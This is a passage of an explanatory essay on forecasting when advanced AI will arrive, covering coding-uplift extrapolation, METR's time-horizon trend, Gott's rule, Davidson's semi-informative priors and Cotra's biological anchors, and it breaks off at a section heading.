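The milestone value of 20 is based on the full AI Futures Model, which gives a median uplift of 32 when Automated Coder arrives. The group lowered this to 20 because the model leaves out the possibility that AI could do coding tasks less efficiently than people. The reduction brings the date forward by less than four months, and even a milestone value of 100 would delay it only to May 2029. That the date depends so little on the milestone value is one reason the group prefers uplift to other measures.

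Only the 4.25 doublings and the 21 months are calculated. All three inputs are judgements, although two of them started from survey or experimental data. The assumption that the doubling time will stay constant is also a judgement. The formula gives a single date, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to replace each input with a range, which requires more judgement.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated time horizon and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. They estimated how much revenue rises with each gain in AI capability and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he found striking. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people had chosen the inputs separately. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards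 confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model when he chose his own uplift inputs.

Different measures can also give different dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations for a later milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Extrapolating the AI's research taste (its ability to judge which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that employees reported gave mid-2028.

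### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for this kind of forecast, and it relies much less on opinion than coding uplift does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

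The curve is logistic, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2 for an AI whose 50% horizon is eight hours. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on eight-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

A horizon of eight hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on each eight-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

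METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with the older estimates standing in for the earliest models in the top right figure:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
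| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times in the table depend heavily on the choice of tasks and starting year, which have little to do with AI itself. Measuring largely the same models on a somewhat different set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The starting year makes an even bigger difference, as the trend since 2024 is more than twice as fast as the trend since 2019. Shorter periods track recent progress more closely but contain few models. In August 2025, Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

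*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is easier to estimate than any recent value on it. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. With so few failures, a curve that crosses 50%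 at 10 hours fits the results about as well as one that crosses it at 50 hours. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on this set of tasks, so it needed longer tasks.

Timing a person on a long task can take days per attempt, so METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between one person and another, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing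 its slope.

A factor of 2.3 has a fairly small effect on a forecast. It is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it moves the date by just over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might alter the slope. If it did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than their recorded times suggest.

### What horizon would be enough

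To turn the trend into a date for AGI or Automated Coder, a forecaster must say what horizon the milestone requires. The next table gives the date when the 50% horizon would reach each length, at the current pace and at the older pace of seven months per doubling. It starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Length of task | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
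|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Three years | 7.2 | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| A century | 12.3 | July 2030 | January 2034 |

Requiring a horizon of a century instead of a month makes the forecast date three years later at the current pace and six years later at the older one. Forecasters can only guess which length is right. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he thought Automated Coder required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using by then, this change brings the date forward by about six months.

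On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives an argument for a low threshold. People nearly always divide a project that takes years among several workers, although they can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. Most long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

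Other evidence suggests that even a very long horizon might not be enough. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. They resemble what a new employee could do without knowing the project, and most jobs are messier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. If AI can finish well-specified tasks of any length but still can't be trusted with vague ones, its horizon on METR's tasks could grow without limit while companies still needed their engineers.

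Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside the two companies. Continuing METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes). If the gap stayed at a factor of 133, AI would need about seven more doublings to match its benchmark horizon on real work, which would take about two years at the current pace. Naam thinks it would take longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October.

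Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours is converted from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities (ECI), not measured on METR's tasks, and four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. Even so, a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to such errors, and it is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work.

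### Which curve

The forecaster also has to decide what happens to the doubling time. Three possible curves, all starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, show how much this matters:

| Assumption | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
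| Growth levels off at a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 300 hours | 810 hours |

After a year, the three values would be hard to tell apart because METR's intervals have been so wide. After two years, they range from about five months to more than 27 years of work. The second curve exceeds any length by November 2029, because its doubling times add up to only 36 months. The third curve never reaches a working year.

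Past data can't rule out the third curve, in which growth levels off at a ceiling. On that curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at a time horizon of 40 hours is only 4% slower than with no ceiling. That difference is too small to detect, since METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. METR does not fit such a curve because, until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

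The case for a constant doubling time is that it has described the data well. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. Lifland and colleagues also regard steady exponential growth as a reasonable default for many measures of AI, though they expect uplift to grow faster as Automated Coder approaches. But METR's comparison doesn't cover most of the faster progress of 2025 and 2026.

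This faster progress is the simplest evidence for a curve steeper than an exponential, although a single lasting increase in speed around 2024 would also explain it. A stronger reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps to develop AI. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. Outsiders can't check how METR reached these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

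Another argument for acceleration starts from the fact that people, like AIs, fail more often on longer tasks. If an AI's success rate fell no faster than people's as tasks got longer, there might be no length beyond which people did better, and its horizon relative to theirs would be infinite. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thinks such a jump to infinity is plausible, but calls the trend in this rate of decline noisy and prefers to extrapolate the horizon itself. Cotra's argument about dividing up projects also supports acceleration, since the horizon would rise sharply once AI could manage the pieces.

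Growth may slow if the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. AI companies can raise the share of their computing power that goes to this training only until it takes up nearly all of it. After that, growth depends on total computing power and better methods. Money, chips and electricity limit total computing power, although as of late 2026 none of them had stopped the horizon from doubling.

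The shape of the curve also depends on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of a thermometer, where each degree is the same amount of heat. A benchmark score must level off as it approaches 100%. Recent progress looks linear on Epoch AI's index, which Lifland and colleagues estimate is growing by about 15 points a year, but exponential when measured as a time horizon. A forecaster who extends the curve on each measure can therefore get different dates from the same models.

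Successive doublings of the time horizon are not equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then increased steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from the range where longer tasks were barely harder. That makes the later growth more impressive, because models have kept doubling their horizons even after doublings became harder.

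### How far ahead

Kokotajlo has suggested, as a rule of thumb, extending a trend as far into the future as it reaches into the past. A 1993 argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives the rule some support. If today is a random moment in a trend's duration, the trend has a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted, so following the rule exactly would be right about half the time. More generally, the chance that a trend continues for a further period is its past length divided by the sum of its past length and that period.

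METR's first trend had six years of data behind it in early 2025, enough under the rule to justify extending it to 2031. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about an hour. Three doublings at seven months each would have taken the best models to eight hours by November 2026, but the actual figure was about forty. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of five less than two years into the extension.

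The uplift model fails the test. The surveys behind its doubling time cover seven months, ending in April 2026, so the rule allows an extension only to November 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gives a date of May 2028, 25 months after the last survey. By Gott's formula, the chance that a seven-month trend lasts at least another 25 months is 7/(7 + 25), or about 22%.

The rule does not specify when a trend began, and the choice of start date affects both the trend's measured speed and how long it may continue. Measured from 2019, the task length in METR's trend doubles about every seven months, and the trend may continue until 2034. The faster trend since 2024 may continue only until late 2029, which at the current pace is long enough to reach tasks that take a year but not tasks that take a century.

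## Calculating from the absence of AGI so far

Gott's argument about how long trends last also applies to something that has not happened yet. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If 2026 ends without AGI, the field will have gone 70 years without it. By Gott's formula, the chance of at least ten more years without AGI is 70/(70 + 10), or 87.5%. That leaves a 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, calculated without any knowledge of how AI works.

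In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) developed this kind of reasoning into a fuller method. He wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned each year only how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

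### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson starts from a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. How likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far? It has risen on 100% of the days observed, but three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. He assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at first, and worked out how each observation should change this belief. The result is his rule of succession:

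chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2).

The added numbers act like two imaginary trials before the real ones, one a success and the other a failure.

For AGI, each year from 1957 counts as a trial. All 64 trials up to the end of 2020 failed, so under the rule the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance in 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

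The rule is too optimistic about the early years. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in 1957 and a 91% chance within the first ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month. By 2020 the length of a trial no longer made much difference, but the early optimism still inflated the forecast.

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson compares this to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month. Most buildings stand for many years, and ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year. Gott's formula also leaves out such knowledge.

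### The general formula

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. The simplest version of his method has three inputs:

- *p*, the first-trial probability, is the chance that the first trial succeeds, as judged before anyone has tried;
- *n* is the number of trials that have failed so far;
- *m* is the number of further trials up to the date of the forecast.

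The chance of success within the next *m* trials is then

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

To derive the formula, let *q* be the fixed but unknown chance of success in each trial, and let *b* = 1/p − 1. Beliefs about *q* before the first trial follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability, with density b(1 − q)^(b − 1). Its average, 1/(b + 1), equals *p*. For a known *q*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − q)^n, and averaging this over the beta distribution gives b/(b + n). The chance that the next *m* trials also fail, given that the first *n* did, is b/(b + n + m) divided by b/(b + n), which is (b + n)/(b + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

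Laplace's rule is the case where *p* is 1/2 and *b* is 1. *b* is a number of imaginary failures, which Davidson calls virtual failures. Before any trials have taken place, the forecaster expects a 50% chance of success within the first *b* trials. A forecaster who sets the first-trial probability at 1/300 therefore assumes that, as of 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

| First-trial probability | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures | 2027 to 2036, after 70 failures |
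|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16/81 = 20% | 10/81 = 12% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 = 8.9% | 10/179 = 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 = 4.2% | 10/379 = 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 = 1.5% | 10/1079 = 0.9% |

The last column assumes that AGI does not arrive in the rest of 2026. The two columns have the same denominators because both forecasts end in 2036, 80 trials after the start, so six more years without AGI reduce every forecast by the same proportion, six sixteenths. However high the first-trial probability is, the forecast cannot exceed m/(n + m), which was 20% at the end of 2020 and will be 12.5%, Gott's figure, at the end of 2026.

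The length of a trial no longer matters, provided the forecaster adjusts *p* to match. Switching from years to months multiplies the number of past and future trials by twelve. If the number of virtual failures also increases twelvefold, the fraction stays the same.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The formula is exact, but raising *p* from 1/1000 to 1/100 changes the answer sixfold. Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with four classes of past events.

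He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, so he treated it cautiously and thought a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years was a conservative reading. That corresponds to a *p* of 1/300.

The second class was technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two in history, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumed that such changes are more likely in years of faster technological progress. This suggested a *p* of at most about 1/130. The third class was other transformative technologies that researchers are working on now. If *p* were much above 1/100, the same reasoning would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade. The last class was notable mathematical conjectures.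 In data from AI Impacts, mathematicians solved about one in 170 open conjectures each year, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He used no formula to combine the four. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300, and said that other people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the method depends very heavily on this number. With a *p* of 1/300, 299 of the 363 failures in the calculation at the end of 2020 were virtual, so the result depended more on judgement about how hard AGI should be than on evidence from the history of AI.

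That judgement was supposed to ignore that AGI had not arrived. Davidson conceded in the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that knowing this may have influenced his range. If so, the calculation counts the same failures twice, once in *p* and again in *n*, and its answer is too low.

The start date matters much less. With a *p* of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 4.8% if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. It falls to 2.3% if the count starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. If each year instead counts in proportion to technological progress, which was far slower in ancient times, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 trials and the forecast is 3.1%.

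The full method has one more input, the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula above sets it to 1. Davidson also considers one half reasonable, and using that value lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Counting effort instead of years

AGI seems more likely to arrive in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One is a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, and the other is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system.

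He used percentages because he was uncertain even about the order of magnitude of effort AGI would take. If each researcher's year of work were a separate trial, the field's exponential growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, and he saw no reason for such confidence.

The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so Davidson took that rate as typical and counted it as one trial a year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which makes roughly two and a half trials a year. That gives about 160 failed trials up to 2020 and 40 more trials up to 2036. With a *p* of 1/300, the result is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, about twice the figure for calendar years.

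Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. The 299 virtual failures stay the same, however, so the extra chances have the larger effect. With Laplace's single virtual failure, faster growth would barely change the answer. The adjustment is valid only if the forecaster chose *p* with a field of typical growth in mind. Someone whose 1/300 already allowed for AI's rapid growth would count that growth twice.

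A forecast based on computing power requires an exchange rate between research and computing power. Davidson took his from an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years. He estimated that the total research done had doubled in that time, and concluded that 1% more research was worth about 5% more computing power. He also had to guess how much the largest training run would cost by 2036. The forecast is 7% if that run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

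| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computing power is 15% because Davidson averaged in estimates based on how much computation a human brain performs and how much evolution used. Some of these estimates ignore all failures before AI systems used a certain amount of computing power, which raises the result.

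### Averaging over rival rules

To get a single forecast, Davidson gave each version of the calculation a starting weight and then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. Suppose one version gave a 50% chance of no AGI by then, another gave 25%, and both started with equal weight. The first would end up with twice the weight of the second, or 67% against 33%.

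With this adjustment, being less optimistic in 1956 can lead to a higher forecast later. In the comments on his summary, Davidson considered someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. Under Laplace's rule, AGI was very likely to arrive before 2020, so its absence raises the weight on impossibility above 90%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of 1/2, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29%, and the forecast is 6.3%.

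For his central estimate, Davidson used intuition to assign a weight of 30% to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With low and high inputs, the range was 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. He also calculated that the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025.

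He concluded more generally that the long history of failed attempts to build AGI up to 2020 could not by itself justify a probability much below 5% for 2036. With a *p* of 1/300, there was an 82% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI, so its absence was not very surprising. A forecast of 1% has to rest on a belief, held before counting those failures, that AGI is extremely hard, or on evidence that the method leaves out.

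### Are years independent trials?

The formula treats AI research like repeated throws of a die with an unknown bias where, for any given bias, one throw has no effect on the next. But each year's research builds on the last, and AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* doubted that a "first trial" was a clear enough event to have a sensible probability. One of the report's academic reviewers objected that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the chance of success changes after each one. A government hostile to AI research, or an attack by one country on another that was close to AGI, would also change that chance.

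Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that it made little difference. In the Open Philanthropy report, he tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same. In these models, the chance of success starts very low and rises for some decades. With two required achievements, the forecast for 2036 is 5.4% instead of 4.2%, and with a hundred it is 6.9%. Models in which the steps must come in order also gave forecasts within a factor of two of the simple model's.

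These models agree because none of them includes information about how many steps remain. Suppose a forecaster knows that three independent problems have remained unsolved since 1956, and applies Laplace's rule to each. Each problem then has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance that all three are solved is 0.8%. Davidson's defence therefore works only for someone who knows as little about AI as the person in isolation.

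### Evidence that the method leaves out

Everyone who forecasts AGI knows more than this formula takes into account. For example, AI's time horizon grew about fortyfold between early 2025 and November 2026, but the formula counts 2025 and 2026 only as two more failures to produce AGI. With a *p* of 1/300, they lower the chance of AGI in the following year from 1 in 368 to 1 in 370, just as two years without any progress would have done.

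Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how AI was progressing, what experts expected and what other models predicted. He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust for that evidence. In 2021 he thought they should lower the probability for the next few years, because the best systems were so far from AGI, and raise it for the coming decades, because of surveys of researchers.

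Davidson's 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. To raise it to 50%, a forecaster must think that the evidence the formula leaves out is 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Someone impressed by the progress of 2025 and 2026 might well think so, but the formula can't be used to choose between a factor of 21 and a factor of 5, which would give only 19%.

Davidson also acknowledged that the method is of little use when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving. Extrapolating the trend is a better way to predict the number of transistors on a chip, for example. Time horizon is a similar measure of the speed of AI progress, but forecasters still disagree about what horizon AGI would require. Forecasters who have less trust in any answer to that question have more reason to keep giving some weight to Davidson's method, which doesn't depend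 on the answer.

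## The biological anchors forecast and its guessed inputs

Davidson's method doesn't require an estimate of what it would take to build AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had tried to make such an estimate a year earlier in her 169-page *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated how much computation it might take to train a sufficiently advanced AI and when somebody could afford it. Her method is called biological anchors because its estimates come from comparisons with the brain, the genome and evolution.

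Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns effects, not skills, though such an AI would probably have to be about as capable as people. Her calculation answers a narrower question, which is when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would together have that effect. It has four steps:

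1. Estimate how much computation the training would need with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology.
2. Give each comparison a weight.
3. Project how much effective compute the best-funded developer will have in each year.
4. Read off when this supply reaches the requirement. The requirement is a range of possibilities, so the result is a probability for each year.

### Six estimates of the requirement

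The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Three of Cotra's six anchors start from the brain's processing speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Alexander (2022) explains the middle of that range in *Biological Anchors*. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one operation. Cotra compared engineered systems with evolved ones and decided that an artificial network would need ten times as much computing power, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At about 10 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3.

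Researchers had measured how the amount of training needed by much smaller networks grew with their size. Cotra extended those trends and estimated that training would require *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP, where *H* is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This takes a second for a slot machine and might take ten years for starting a company. The effective horizon affects how much computation training needs, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes what a trained AI can do.

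Nobody knew the right horizon for transformative AI, so Cotra used three ranges, each a thousand times longer than the last. The middle range runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 30,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours, which gives a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor instead treats a person's development from birth to adulthood as the training. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the roughly one billion seconds from birth to age 32 gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what GPT-3 needed. Cotra thought this far too low, because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency and because a requirement that small would have meant that existing AI systems had a good chance of already being transformative. She used her judgement to raise the median to 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the calculated figure.

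For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at once (10²⁰) and the computation each one did (10⁵ FLOP per second). For the last figure, she treated every animal as a nematode worm. For the genome anchor, she assumed a model that runs about as fast as a human brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

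| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a human childhood and youth | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
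| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six are much too low | higher | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI and the weights from *Biological Anchors*. Epoch AI reverses two of the weights, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, which would make the forecast slightly later. Cotra's weights are purely her opinion of how plausible each comparison is.

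### From computation to a date

Three trends determine when a developer can meet the requirement: better algorithms reduce it, computation gets cheaper, and companies spend more. The table shows how Cotra arrived at the main inputs to the whole calculation.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's processing speed | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Derived from synapse counts and signal rates, with a judged cost per signal |
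| Allowance for artificial networks | 10 times the brain | Judged |
| Training needed by a brain-sized network | *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP | Derived from measurements on much smaller networks |
| Effective horizon *H* | 1 second to 32 years | Judged |
| Weights of the anchors | 5% to 30% | Judged |
| Price of computation in 2020 | $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP | Measured |
| Fall in price | Halves every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold | Judged; the recent pace was 3 to 4 years |
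| Largest training budget in 2025 | $1 billion | Derived by extending a measured trend |
| Growth of that budget after 2025 | Doubles every 2 years, up to 1% of GDP | Judged, with past megaprojects as a guide |
| Better algorithms | Halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit | Judged, starting from a measured 16 months |

To get a date from the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required training computation every two years until they had reduced it a thousandfold.

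| Year | Requirement | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $13,000 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $590 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $1.2 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2044 | 3 × 10³¹ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $390 billion | $430 billion |

The budget first exceeds the cost in about 2044. By then the budget has reached its ceiling of 1% of an American economy that grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. The example treats each limit as a sudden stop. If prices level off gradually, the date is somewhat later.

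For each anchor, Cotra used a distribution covering many orders of magnitude rather than a single requirement as in this example. She combined the distributions using the weights and calculated, for each year, the probability that a developer could afford the training. The result was about 8% before 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% before 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that these results were close to her overall view at the time.

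### The input with the least research behind it

When Cotra published the draft, she warned that many of its inputs were not pinned down well. Of the model's four main components (the 2020 requirement, algorithms, prices and spending), she had spent the least time on algorithms. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", she wrote.

Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's OpenAI study of image recognition, which Davidson later used too. Hernandez and Brown took six systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, which means algorithms became 1.7 times as efficient each year.

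Cotra knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace, but decided not to examine it in detail because most of it predated the deep learning boom and didn't concern machine learning. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew the results, told her they suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the 16-month halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Recognising images is a narrow task with a clear test, so many researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress in reducing the compute needed to train one would have to come indirectly, from work on other systems. That progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These are sensible reasons, but they don't imply any particular number of months. She said there was a great deal of room for judgement and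 that some readers would prefer a shorter halving time.

Her halving times correspond to algorithms becoming about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The small difference between 1.3 and 1.7 compounds every year, whereas the anchors, which differ by a factor of ten trillion, enter the calculation only once.

In an early test of the model's sensitivity in 2022, Alexander changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once. He gave the lifetime and evolution anchors more weight, lowered the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier, while smaller budgets and slower price falls make it later, so the effects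 partly cancelled out and hid the model's sensitivity to each input. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to avoid this.

### What happened to the growth rates

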